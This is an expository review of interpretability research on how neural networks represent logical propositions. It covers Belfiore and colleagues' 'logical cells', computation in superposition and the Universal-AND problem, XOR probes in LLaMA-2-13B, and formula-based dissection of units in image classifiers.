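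Suppose a unit is positive at every angle when the hand acts (H) and when eye and hand act together (EH). By contraposition, negative activity rules out H and EH, which leaves only the eye acting alone (E). Positive activity leaves all three cases possible, because the unit is also positive at some angles in E. Belfiore and colleagues call such units *logical cells*. Their activity settles at a fixed value under some condition, so the opposite sign implies a proposition about the input.

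Of the 35 units, 10 could identify E in this way, 12 could identify H and 13 could identify EH. Each was informative only over the range of angles where its third curve had the unusual sign. Belfiore and colleagues checked by inspection that the ranges for each actor together cover the circle. At every angle, therefore, at least one unit identifies the actor, but which one depends on the angle.

When the second hidden layer had 25 units, 23 were logical cells, and eight were of a new kind. Each of the eight was always positive for one actor and always negative for another, so a positive activity ruled out the second actor and a negative activity ruled out the first. The table gives the counts for both networks and for a third whose second hidden layer had 50 units. It also gives Belfiore and colleagues' score for individual units, which counts 1/2 for a sign that identifies an actor and 1/4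 for a sign that only rules one out.

| Unit's sign across all angles | Score | One hidden layer (50 units) | Second of two layers (25 units) | Second of two layers (50 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for two actors, same sign | 1/2 | 35 | 7 | 17 |
| Constant for two actors, opposite signs | 1/2 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Constant for all three, signs differ | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Constant for one actor | 1/4 | 5 | 7 | 26 |
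| Constant for all three, same sign | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The three networks hardly differ in average score per unit (0.38, 0.40 and 0.36). The eight new units show why Belfiore and colleagues warn that the value of a group of units isn't the sum of its members' values.

### Deducing the actor from three signs

These eight units came in three types:

| Type | Positive implies | Negative implies |
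|---|---|---|
| I | E or H | E or EH |
| II | E or EH | H or EH |
| III | E or H | H or EH |

If only the eye acts, unit II must be positive, since a negative sign would imply "H or EH", which is false. Unit III must be positive for the same reason. Unit I can have either sign, because both of its implications allow E. The action can also be inferred from the signs. A positive II implies "E or EH" and a positive III implies "E or H", and only E satisfies both. If only the hand acts, I must be positive and II negative, which leaves only H. If eye and hand act together, I and III must both be negative, which leaves only EH.

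Six of the eight possible sign patterns identify an actor in this way, with two patterns for each actor. The other two, (+, +, −) and (−, −, +), are contradictory, so no input can produce them as long as the implications hold. The deduction does not depend on the angle, because the signs it uses are constant across angles. The layer had two units of type I, three of type II and three of type III, so it contained 18 such trios.

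The proof is valid, but it doesn't require the units to do anything like reasoning. A type I unit separates H from EH and can vary freely on E, a type II unit separates E from H, and a type III unit separates E from EH. Engineers have long built multiclass classifiers from pairwise comparisons, and comparing all three pairs always settles a choice among three classes. The three signs must therefore identify the actor, regardless of how the units came to have them.

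Belfiore and colleagues propose scoring a whole layer by counting the propositions that follow from each sign pattern that real inputs can produce. The score is the lowest count, as a share of the propositions that someone who knew the answer could deduce. A layer would score 1 if every pattern determined the actor. They consider the ranking of their networks evident and don't calculate the score for each.

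The results depended heavily on the shape of the network and on how its output was coded. With three hidden layers, 18 of the 25 units in the last one had constant, opposite signs for two actors or constant signs for all three, and none relied on a range of angles as the original 35 had. But widening the second of two hidden layers from 25 to 50 units had the opposite effect, as the last column of the table shows. That network had 5,450 weights and the one with three hidden layers had 4,725, so the number of weights doesn't explain the difference. Belfiore and colleagues suspect that overfitting is at least part of the cause.

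They also tried replacing the triangle with a single output that should be −1 for E, 0 for H and 1 for EH. The networks still classified well, but with one or two hidden layers, the signs of the units were no longer enough to deduce the actor. The difficulty always involved H, the actor in the middle. Belfiore and colleagues concede that their observations of the units don't explain how these networks succeeded. The networks could therefore do the task without logical cells, and whether such cells appeared depended on the geometry of the output.

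### Two coloured bars

In the second task, the network sees a red bar and a green bar on a line or a circle with about 100 positions. Fifty-five input units detect red and another 55 detect green, each responding to colour near its own position. In the first version the bars have fixed lengths, 5 for red and 3 for green in a space of length 18, and the network has to choose one of three answers. With R(x) for "x is red" and G(x) for "x is green", these are:

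- Disjoint (D): for all x, not (R(x) and G(x)).
- Included (II): for all x, if G(x) then R(x).
- Intersecting only (IO): there is an x with G(x) and R(x), and there is a y with G(y) and not R(y).

"Included" is the first-order sentence "every green point is also red". With 100 positions, each formula is equivalent to a long Boolean one. IO can also be written as "not D and not II", because its first half is the negation of D and its second half is the negation of II.

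Belfiore and colleagues classed a unit as type D if it settled at one extreme for disjoint bars and at the other extreme for the rest, and defined types II and IO in the same way. They counted these types in networks of different depths:

| Space | Hidden layers | Layer inspected | D | II | IO | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | second, 50 units | 20 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 | second, 25 units | 6 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
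| Circle | 3 | second, 50 units | 26 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 3 | third, 25 units | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Line | 2 | second, 50 units | 21 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| Line | 3 | second, 50 units | 17 | 22 | 0 | 11 |
| Line | 3 | third, 25 units | 15 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

In two rows for the line, the unit counts don't match the layer size. One row totals 49 for a layer of 50, and the other totals 26 for a layer of 25. The counts seem to come from single trained networks, since Belfiore and colleagues leave the variability of the counts to further study.

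On the circle, the networks with two hidden layers learned a solution that resembles Fourier analysis, which builds a function out of waves. In the first hidden layer, a unit's activity rose and fell like a wave as one of the bars moved round the circle. In the second, the waves depended on the difference between the two bars' positions, which is useful because rotating both bars together never changes the answer. Belfiore and colleagues think the IO units arose because a wave with three cycles happens to approximate IO well.

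With three hidden layers, the last layer no longer contained this solution. Every unit there had a sharp boundary between −1 and +1, and none was of type IO. The network could still give all three answers, because one D unit and one II unit are enough. If the D unit is positive for disjoint bars and the II unit for included ones, the signs (+, −) mean D, (−, +) mean II and (−, −) mean IO. Belfiore and colleagues link the absence of IO units to the greater complexity of the formula for IO.

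But the geometry of the bars offers a simpler explanation for the absence. When the lengths are fixed at 5 and 3, the answer depends only on the distance between the bars' centres. The green bar is included if that distance is at most 1, and the bars are disjoint if it is at least 4. D and II therefore each need one cut-off, while IO covers the distances in between and needs two. A network that learned to compare a distance with two cut-offs would develop the same types of unit, and nothing in it would correspond to "for all".

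### Changed lengths and colours

Belfiore and colleagues tested the fixed-length version on bars it had not been trained on. Lengthening the bars from 3 and 5 to 4 and 6 raised the error rate from about 1% to 12%. Swapping the colours without changing the lengths also gave 12%, and making both changes together gave 8%.

A network that used only the two cut-offs would still treat bars at a distance of 4 as disjoint, although the longer bars separate only at 5. On the circle, about 11% of random placements fall between those distances, which is close to the 12% observed. But the cut-offs don't explain the other results. A rule based on distance alone would make no errors after a colour swap, as long as the shorter bar inside the longer one still counted as "included". The network must therefore also have learned something that depended on colour.

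The units' behaviour after the swap also counts against the quantified formula. Units that had saturated wherever one colour appeared without the other now did so with the colours reversed, so they were responding to the short bar and the long bar. Belfiore and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had discovered the importance of length. But when the green bar is longer, "every green point is also red" is false of every display, so units that computed that sentence would have treated all the swapped displays as "not included". The network's units fit "the shorter bar lies inside the longer one" better.

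In a second version, Belfiore and colleagues trained the network on bars of either colour with lengths 2, 4, 6 and 8 in a space of length 23, and tested it on lengths 3, 5 and 7. There were now four possible answers, because "red inside green" and "green inside red" counted separately. The error was about 1% in both training and testing. Transfer was much better than before, although the test lengths lie between the training lengths.

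The last hidden layer had nine D units, five II units (positive for one answer to nesting and negative for non-nesting, or the reverse, whichever bar was inside), three units for red inside green, six for green inside red and two that fitted none of these types. The signs of those two, numbered 1 and 25, settle the answer between them:

| Unit 1 | Unit 25 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| + | + | green inside red |
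| + | − | intersecting only |
| − | + | disjoint |
| − | − | red inside green |

A positive sign on unit 1 means "intersecting only, or green inside red", a concept that a person would be unlikely to choose. The pair determines the answer because each unit splits the four answers into two groups of two, and the groupings differ. An II unit also splits them into two groups of two, with both kinds of nesting in one group. By the paper's definitions, either member of the pair combined with any of the five II units should therefore also determine the answer, although Belfiore and colleagues single out only this pair.

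In one variant they included bars that coincided exactly and showed them as often as the other cases. Accuracy stayed good, but most of the logical behaviour disappeared, so they left coinciding bars out of the main experiment.

### Early copies of the answer

Belfiore and colleagues call it a fundamental result that every proposition they found belongs to the algebra generated by the output classes. This means that each is a class or an "or" of several classes, such as "D or red inside green". They also looked for propositions outside this algebra. In the second version, for example, they plotted each unit separately for displays with a longer red bar and displays with a longer green bar. No unit represented "red is longer", which is outside the algebra, although it would have been useful because together with an II unit it determines which bar is inside.

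They then added a blue bar to half the displays and doubled the classes to six, so that each of the three original answers had one class with blue and one without. In the last hidden layer, five units responded to whether blue was present, and others responded to D or II only when blue was present. Two units were positive when blue was absent and the green bar was included, or when blue was present and the bars were disjoint. Nobody had specified these compound conditions for a hidden unit, but they are again unions of output classes.

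A unit that responds to a union of classes may be an early copy of the answer rather than a step towards it. Research on *neural collapse* gives a reason to expect such copies in classifiers generally. Late in training, the inputs of each class come to produce nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. According to *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), the variation within classes also shrinks from layer to layer, relative to the variation between them. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most of the hidden layers they examined, and usually more in deeper ones.

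If a unit's activity is nearly constant within each class and not close to zero, its sign splits the classes into two groups. A positive sign then implies that the input belongs to a class in the positive group. This is enough to make the unit a logical cell, and its proposition must lie in the output algebra. The steep tanh would help by pushing class averages towards −1 or +1.

The difference between the two tasks fits this account. The bar networks only had to classify, and the units in their last layer became constant within each class. The actor networks also had to output the angle, so their activations couldn't collapse to one point per actor, and many of their units still varied with the angle. However, the geometry of the bars explains the absence of IO units better than collapse does. Collapse also doesn't erase every difference within a class. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026),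 the usual measure of variation within classes fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the last hidden layer, while a measure based on topology rose.

The theory that accompanies the experiments is compatible with this reading. In *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, Belfiore and Bennequin (2021) describe networks using topos theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns a logic to a structure. In a simple chain of layers, a proposition in this logic becomes increasingly determined towards the last layer. They say this usually matches what an outside observer can deduce about the output. A network whose layers held progressively cleaner copies of its answer would show the same pattern.

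The network could also identify the actor without any propositions. Belfiore and colleagues set κ to 1 for the eye, 2 for the hand and 1.5 for both. The most active input unit therefore reaches about 0.34 for an eye movement and 0.52 for a hand movement, whatever the angle. A later unit could have a constant sign for each actor just because it responds to how peaked the input is.

Belfiore and colleagues write that whether a unit counts as saturated depends on the data, on the network and its error measure, and on "our own choice" of intermediate propositions, since nobody can test all of them. Their automatic procedure also needs cut-offs. It divides activity into three intervals at −1/3 and 1/3, and counts a unit as logical for a condition if more than 80% of its activities under that condition fall in one interval. For most logical units in the deeper networks, the figure was around 95%.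 But if two indicators are each right for 95% of inputs, a deduction that needs both could fail for up to 10%.

In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022) treat a unit's activity as a degree of truth that takes one of a fixed number of values from 0 to 1. They then use a logic program to check whether a trained network satisfies a given formula, which an analyst has to propose. One version of their logic defines "a and b" as max(a + b − 1, 0), the same calculation the ReLU unit for AND performs. They tested the method on small networks, including one with three hidden units.

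### Comparing the weights with the logic

All the evidence so far concerns matching. To test whether the network with the blue bar also uses its logical cells, Belfiore and colleagues compared the cells with the weights that lead to the output. For each trio of units in the last hidden layer, they built a table A with a row for each unit and sign and a column for each of the six classes. An entry is 0 if that sign rules out the class and 1 otherwise. About 5% of the trios could settle all six classes.

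They then multiplied A by W, the matrix of weights from the trio to the six outputs. The product M = WA estimates how strongly an input of each class pushes each output through these three units. If the weights carried out the deduction, M should be close to the identity matrix, with each class pushing mainly its own output. They scored this as

(sum of |entries on the diagonal of M|) − (1/6)(sum of |all entries of M|).

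Trios that could settle more classes tended to have higher scores and larger weights. Belfiore and colleagues conclude that the weights "precisely perform the proofs".

The correlation is better evidence of use than a match alone, because it suggests that the output layer relies most on the units that separate the classes well. But almost any trained output layer should show this correlation, whether or not the network is carrying out a proof, because training reduces error by giving large weights to units that separate the classes cleanly. The score also grows with the size of the weights, so it isn't independent of the weight size it is compared with. And because the score uses absolute values, a trio that pushed every input away from its correct class would score as highly as one that pushed every input towards it.

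Belfiore and colleagues didn't remove or alter any hidden unit. They list resistance to the loss of a few cells as worth studying, but report no test of it. Neromyliotis and Moschovakis had tested the effect of removing inputs from their own network. They deleted input neurons at random, repeating this 200 times for each number of neurons deleted, and retrained the network each time. Deleting many neurons whose preferred direction differed between eye and hand made the network worse at identifying the actor, while deleting many of the others made it worse at finding the direction. Because of the retraining, these results show what information the neurons supply, but not which units a trained network depends on.

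The proof about the three actors would be easy to test by intervention. During an eye movement, type II and type III units are positive. Suppose the type I units are positive too, and an experimenter switches every type II unit to negative while leaving the others unchanged. The pattern (+, −, +) implies H, so a network that used these units as the proof describes should output "hand". If it still output "eye", its output would not depend on these signs alone.

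It's also unclear whether logical cells come with better performance. *Logical Information Cells I* reports in its introduction that networks with one hidden layer already reach the minimum error of about 1% in both tasks, and that further layers only maintain it. Its section on coloured bars instead reports a dramatic drop in errors between one hidden layer and two. If the introduction is right, logical cells appeared with depth even though accuracy didn't improve, but if the later section is right, some of them may have accompanied a better solution. In both accounts, the error stayed at about 1% between two and three hidden layers, so the change from waves to sharply divided D and II units didn't depend on better accuracy.

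No independent group appears to have published a replication. Belfiore and coauthors thank three colleagues for confirming the preliminary results in their own experiments, but give no details. The 2024 survey *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* covers this line of research but doesn't repeat the experiments. Belfiore and coauthors also mention later networks with loops, which they say developed propositions outside the output algebra. It would be much harder to dismiss such units as early copies of the answer, but their paper cites only an internal Huawei report for these networks.

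## Logical operations spread across many units

Belfiore and colleagues could sort hidden units by hand because the sign of a single unit often implied a proposition. But a layer can also compute "A and B" across many units, none of which computes it alone and each of which takes part in many other operations. Inspecting those units one at a time would not reveal "A and B".

This possibility comes from research on *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across many units, and the patterns overlap, so a readout for one feature picks up some interference from any others that are present. The interference stays small if the features are *sparse*, meaning only a few are present at once. In *computation in superposition*, a layer also uses overlapping patterns to compute new features, such as ANDs of the stored ones.

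### The Universal-AND problem

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea as the Universal-AND problem. A layer of ReLU units receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them 1 at once. For each pair of inputs, there must be a weighted sum of the layer's activations, plus a constant, that is within a small error ε of the pair's AND for every permitted combination of inputs.

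The limit on the error ensures that the readout isn't computing the logical operation itself. A linear probe with a threshold can detect "A and B" from separate units for A and B, but a weighted sum without a threshold can only approximate it. The best approximation, (a + b)/2 − 1/4, gives −0.25 when neither input is active, 0.25 when one is and 0.75 when both are, so it is off by 0.25 in every case. A readout with a smaller error must therefore depend on something the layer has computed.

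A layer with one unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), for each pair of inputs solves the problem exactly. This takes 4,950 units for 100 inputs and 499,500 for 1,000.

Hänni and colleagues' construction uses the same units for different pairs of inputs. Each unit has a weight of 1 from a random subset of the inputs, a weight of 0 from the rest and a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are active. The readout for "A and B" is the average activity of the units whose subsets contain both A and B.

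Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 units, and each unit's subset includes each input with probability 0.1. About 100 units then have both A and B in their subsets. If A and B are the only active inputs, each of these units has an activity of 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1. If A and C are active instead, only the 10 or so units that also include C respond, and the average is about 0.1. If C and D are active, about one of the 100 units includes both, and the average is about 0.01. Each unit responds to about 5,000 different pairs, so no single unit computes A AND B, but the average over the 100 units still separates true from false.

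Hänni and colleagues prove that, for fixed s and ε, the number of units needs to grow only as a power of log m. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the bound contains the eighth power of the logarithm, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. For an error of 0.25, the bound's factor of 1/ε² raises that to about 400 billion, ignoring constants, compared with 500 billion for one unit per pair. The theorem is therefore informative about how the required number of units grows, but it guarantees little reduction in that number at realistic sizes.

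Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how far such sharing can go. In their version, the inputs and outputs are themselves in superposition, and a single architecture must be able to compute any list of ANDs, in any order, given suitable weights. The number of weights needed can therefore be bounded by counting the possible lists. The 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs have 4,950! possible orders, so the weights need about 53,600 bits to specify one of them. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 6,700 weights, or one square layer 82 units wide. In general, k ANDs need at least on the order of √(k log k) units, and Adler and Shavit's own construction uses on the order of √k · log k. Storing k sparse features can take as few as log k units, so computing new features takes many more units than storing them.

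Shi and colleagues explain that Hänni and colleagues' Universal-AND layer, whose width grows only with a power of log m, doesn't violate this lower bound because it performs a different task. The layer always computes the same full set of ANDs, and its width doesn't account for the readout, which picks out the wanted pair.

### The circuit that training found

These are constructions, and gradient descent might find something else. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the Universal-AND problem with 100 inputs, 1,000 ReLU units and exactly three active inputs at a time. A linear readout had to produce the AND of every pair of inputs. With three active inputs, 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs active, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. Newgas weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally; otherwise the "neither" pairs would have dominated training.

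The trained layer was dense, with every unit connected to every input and contributing to every output. Each unit's incoming weights settled near two values, one positive and one negative, and Newgas saw no pattern in which inputs got the positive value and which got the negative one. In a typical unit, about three quarters of the weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25.

To see how such units yield "A and B", take any two inputs a and b and sort the units by their weights from those two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the four classes have these activities:

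| Class | Weights from a and b | Neither active | Only a active | Only b active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is AND. Without the ReLU, this row would be 0 in every column, because classes A and C together contain the same weights as B1 and B2 together. When both inputs are active, the totals before the ReLU are 0.25, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.45, and 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0. The ReLU replaces the three negative totals with 0 and leaves 0.25, which the readout multiplies by 4.

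A class A unit is most active when a and b are both present, but it has a weight of 0.1 from about 75 inputs and responds just as strongly to any two of them, which makes about 2,800 pairs. It is therefore not an AND unit for a and b specifically. A unit in class A for one pair may be in class C for another, which is how 1,000 units can together compute 4,950 ANDs.

The table leaves out the third active input, which adds either 0.1 or −0.25 to each unit's total. If three quarters of the weights are 0.1, about 563 units are in class A, 188 each in B1 and B2, and 63 in C. When the readout averages over each class, the third input raises the expected result from 1 to 1.05 if the AND is true and leaves it at 0 if the AND is false. Chance differences between the classes add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 when both inputs are active and 0.12 when neither is. The noise is larger when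 neither is active mainly because class C has few units, so the readout has to give each of them a large weight.

The design broke down when too many inputs were active at once. With about 10 or more of the 100 inputs active, training began to favour poorer solutions. In one, the output was roughly 0.4(a + b), which isn't a logical operation.

Newgas argues that the dense circuit performs better than the sparse construction because it averages over more units. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout's noise is proportional to s²/d in the dense circuit and to s/(√d log² m) in the sparse one, where s is the number of active inputs, m is the total number of inputs and d is the number of units. The dense circuit should therefore perform better in wide layers with few active inputs. This estimate uses several unproved approximations and describes very large layers. With 100 inputs and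 1,000 units, the sparse construction would hardly be sparse, because its formula for the probability of a connection, log² m/√d, gives 0.67 with natural logarithms.

Newgas also trained with weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. The total penalty for ten weights of 0.1 is a tenth of the penalty for a single weight of 1, so weight decay favours spreading a computation across many weights. The trained network didn't give each pair its own unit, even when it had enough units to do so.

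### ANDs that the labels never mention

Newgas's network was given the correct value of every AND during training, whereas a classifier is given only a class label and has to learn any ANDs it uses without being shown their values. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) tested this second case in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output to output whether a formula was true. The formula was an OR of eight ANDs, each joining two of the inputs, such as "x₃ and x₁₁".

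In a representative network, x₃ and x₁₁ had positive weights into the same six units, and each of those units had a positive weight to the output. The network computed "x₉ and x₁₃" with four units, two of which it also used for "x₃ and x₁₁". Each unit had a negative bias, so it responded mainly when two of its inputs were present together. One unit contributed to four of the eight ANDs.

Shared units can cause false alarms. The inputs x₃ and x₄ belong to different ANDs but have two units in common, so together they produce some evidence for "true". The network offset this with units that had negative weights to the output. In those units, the two inputs of an AND tended to have weights of opposite sign, so each unit responded to one input without the other and counted against "true".

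With 16 units and eight ANDs, each AND could have had a unit to itself. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent reached a solution with shared units because there are many more solutions of that kind, but they don't prove it.

They also recovered the formula from the first-layer weights. For each input, their program found the other input whose weights were most similar in absolute value. This almost always gave the right pairs when the network had seen enough examples to generalise well. The method relies on knowing in advance that the formula consists of pairs, but it can extract rules from a layer in which no single unit represents a rule.

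Further experiments suggest that the type of shared code depends on the task and on how error is measured. Earlier work trained a network with 50 hidden units to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs, and its low error looked like evidence of computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the low error to a side effect of the architecture, which mixed the inputs into the targets. Without this mixing, the network computed ReLU for half of the inputs and ignored the rest.

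In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which heavily penalizes ignoring an input completely. The network then handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, which is closer to Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction than to Newgas's dense circuit. Moving one input's activity onto another input's units always made the second input's output the largest. This is good evidence that the network used the code, but the network was computing ReLU(x), which is not a logical operation.

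### Random layers also make ANDs readable

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights also solves the Universal-AND problem when the inputs are sparse, so a layer can make ANDs readable without training. Their readout for "A and B" adds the activations of units whose weights from A and B have the same sign and subtracts the activations of units whose weights have opposite signs.

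This works for much the same reason as Newgas's circuit. Suppose the weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there are no biases, and only A and B can be active. The average activities are then:

| Active inputs | Units with same-sign weights | Units with opposite-sign weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

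Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives AND. The units with same-sign weights correspond to classes A and C, and the others to B1 and B2.

Newgas tested this by freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. With 10,000 units, the readout weights formed a pattern similar to that in the fully trained network. Training the first layer as well lowered the error only by a constant factor. Newgas therefore suggests an alternative explanation, that a linear readout can recover any Boolean function of sparse features, with some error, if the features are stored randomly enough.

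XOR is one such function. With the activities in Newgas's table,

(20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C

equals 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is active and 0 otherwise. A probe that detects "A and B" or "A xor B" in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network learned the operation, since the network may just have mixed its features thoroughly enough. This is why Barez and colleagues advise comparing such probes with probes on random representations.

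### XORs in language models

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) tested the language model LLaMA-2-13B on true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the other half, then trained linear probes on the model's activations at the final full stop. A probe could classify the statements almost perfectly by whether they either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. It's hard to see why a language model would need that combination.

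Chance is a poor baseline here because "A or B" agrees with "A xor B" in three of the four cases, so a probe that detects only OR scores 75% when the cases are equally common. After Marks shuffled the weights within the model, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that random readability could explain the XORs. The shuffled model is evidence against the simplest version of that idea, since its weights were random too. It doesn't contradict their theorem, which applies to a sufficiently wide layer with sparse inputs. The shuffled model passes text through many layers, and neither condition is guaranteed to hold. One commenter on Marks's post fed artificial data through ten random ReLU layers and could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

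Training therefore seems to have made the XOR readable in LLaMA, possibly as a by-product. Marks's preferred explanation, held with little confidence, is that the model computes many useful features that correlate slightly with combinations of "Alice" and "not", and the probe adds up these weak signals. Another commenter proposed interference, in which the model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. If the difference is consistent, a probe can use it to detect the XOR of the two. Others thought the model might compute XORs because they are useful. Early layers could compute many combinations before the model has determined which it will need, and a combination involving "not" is more likely than most to help predict text.

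The finding may not be general. In a similar experiment on a different model, a commenter detected each feature with over 90% accuracy but never got above 75% on the XOR, and described the result as preliminary. Commenters also found that XOR probes on the much smaller Pythia-70m beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Marks's main dataset was also small, with 3,000 statements for a model with 5,120 activations per layer. In the discussion, Marks acknowledged that splitting such a small dataset made the training and test sets dependent on each other, and reran the probes on 10,000 inputs as a check.

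If XORs are readable everywhere, it is puzzling that probes ever work on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for A on examples where B is always false. "A" and "A xor B" have the same value on every training example, but opposite values when B is true. A probe that relied equally on both would do no better than chance on examples where B is true. Yet Marks found that a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements.

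Newgas's circuit offers a possible explanation. Reading XOR from it takes four class weights whose squares sum to about 267, compared with 46 for reading A alone. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, so the probe should rely mostly on A. Marks's data partly fit this, because the model's activations varied more along the directions for "Alice" and "not" than along the one for their XOR.

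### From readable to used

The survey by Shi and colleagues grades claims about features on six levels. The first level is that a layer's activity carries some information about the feature, and the second is that a specified type of decoder can read the feature accurately. A successful linear probe for "A and B" reaches the second level. The claim that the network uses the feature belongs to the fifth level. To support it, an experimenter must change the feature and see the network's behaviour change through the proposed pathway. At the sixth level, the explanation must also predict the results of new interventions.

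Hänni and colleagues' random layers have been cited as the reason a probe can't settle whether a network relies on an AND. Hänni and colleagues extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, which search a network's activations for sparse features without being told what to look for. Some of the features these autoencoders find may also be readable without later computation using them.

Removing units one at a time can also make an operation this spread out look unused. In Newgas's circuit, deleting a single unit lowers the result for a true AND by at most about 0.0025 if the readout averages over each class. To switch "A and B" from true to false, an experimenter would have to change a pattern across hundreds of units without switching the thousands of other ANDs that depend on the same units.

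## Fitting logical formulas to units in image and text classifiers

Belfiore and colleagues used angles and bars as inputs, so they could plot each unit's activity over the whole range of inputs. This is impossible with photographs or sentences, so for larger classifiers researchers take thousands of labelled examples, record where a unit is most active, and have a program search for the logical formula that best picks out the same places. The method examines one unit at a time, so it can't find an AND spread over hundreds of units. Unlike a probe, it adds no trained component that might compute the concept itself. But a program that can choose among billions of formulas will find one that fits almost any unit to some degree, so a good score needs careful interpretation.

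### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the method for single concepts. They used pictures in which labels mark the objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each unit, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activity at each position. Because a convolutional layer works on a coarse grid, the program enlarges this map to the size of the picture.
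2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activities exceed, counting every position in every picture. The pixels above it form the unit's active region.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the active region and the labelled region, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. The result is the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap.
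4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the last step from single concepts to formulas. One of their examples is a unit that responds to water. Suppose its active region has 1,000 pixels and no pixel is labeled both "water" and "river". The pixel counts below are invented, but they reproduce the scores reported for this unit (0.14, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.16).

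| Formula | Pixels it picks out | Of these, active | Pixels in either region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2,000 | 360 | 2,640 | 0.136 |
| river | 700 | 130 | 1,570 | 0.083 |
| water or river | 2,700 | 490 | 3,210 | 0.153 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 2,300 | 460 | 2,840 | 0.162 |

Adding "or river" brings in 130 active pixels and 570 inactive ones. An OR raises the IoU whenever the ratio of new active pixels to new inactive ones exceeds the current IoU, and here the ratio is 0.23. Adding "and not blue" removes 30 active pixels and 370 inactive ones. That ratio is only 0.08, so removing the inactive pixels raises the IoU more than removing the active ones lowers it.

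The same rule makes a poor formula's score easy to raise. At an IoU of 0.136, adding any concept with more than 12% of its pixels in the active region raises it, even if the concept is unrelated to water.

With over a thousand concepts, a program can't try every formula, so Mu and Andreas used *beam search*. It keeps the 10 best single concepts, extends each with every other concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the 10 best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. The search misses a good formula if its first part scores too low to be kept.

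These formulas are Boolean, and each applies to one pixel at a time. "Table and kitchen" can pick out the pixels of a table in a kitchen, because the scene label "kitchen" covers every pixel in the picture. "Dog and cat" picks out almost no pixels, since the two animals rarely share any, so the method can't express "the picture contains a dog and a cat". Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" to later work.

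### Formulas for a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They used images from the ADE20K dataset, labelled with 1,105 concepts. The best single concept for each unit had an average IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised this to 0.099, and longer ones added little.

Longer formulas sometimes corrected a misleading label. The best single concept for one unit was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, scored 0.17, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

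They then inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their formulas by hand:

| What the formula combines | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| things with related names | 50 | skyscraper or lighthouse or water tower |
| things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle or autobus or fire escape |
| one concept without another | 10 | (water or river) and not blue |
| at least some unrelated things | 40 | operating room or castle or bathroom |

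Few of these formulas are good evidence that a unit computes a logical operation. Mu and Andreas interpret the unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes as a detector of vertical rails. Its formula contains an OR only because the dataset has no label for vertical rails. In the last row, the OR may just list several things that share a unit, as happens in superposition. The sorting also relied on human judgement.

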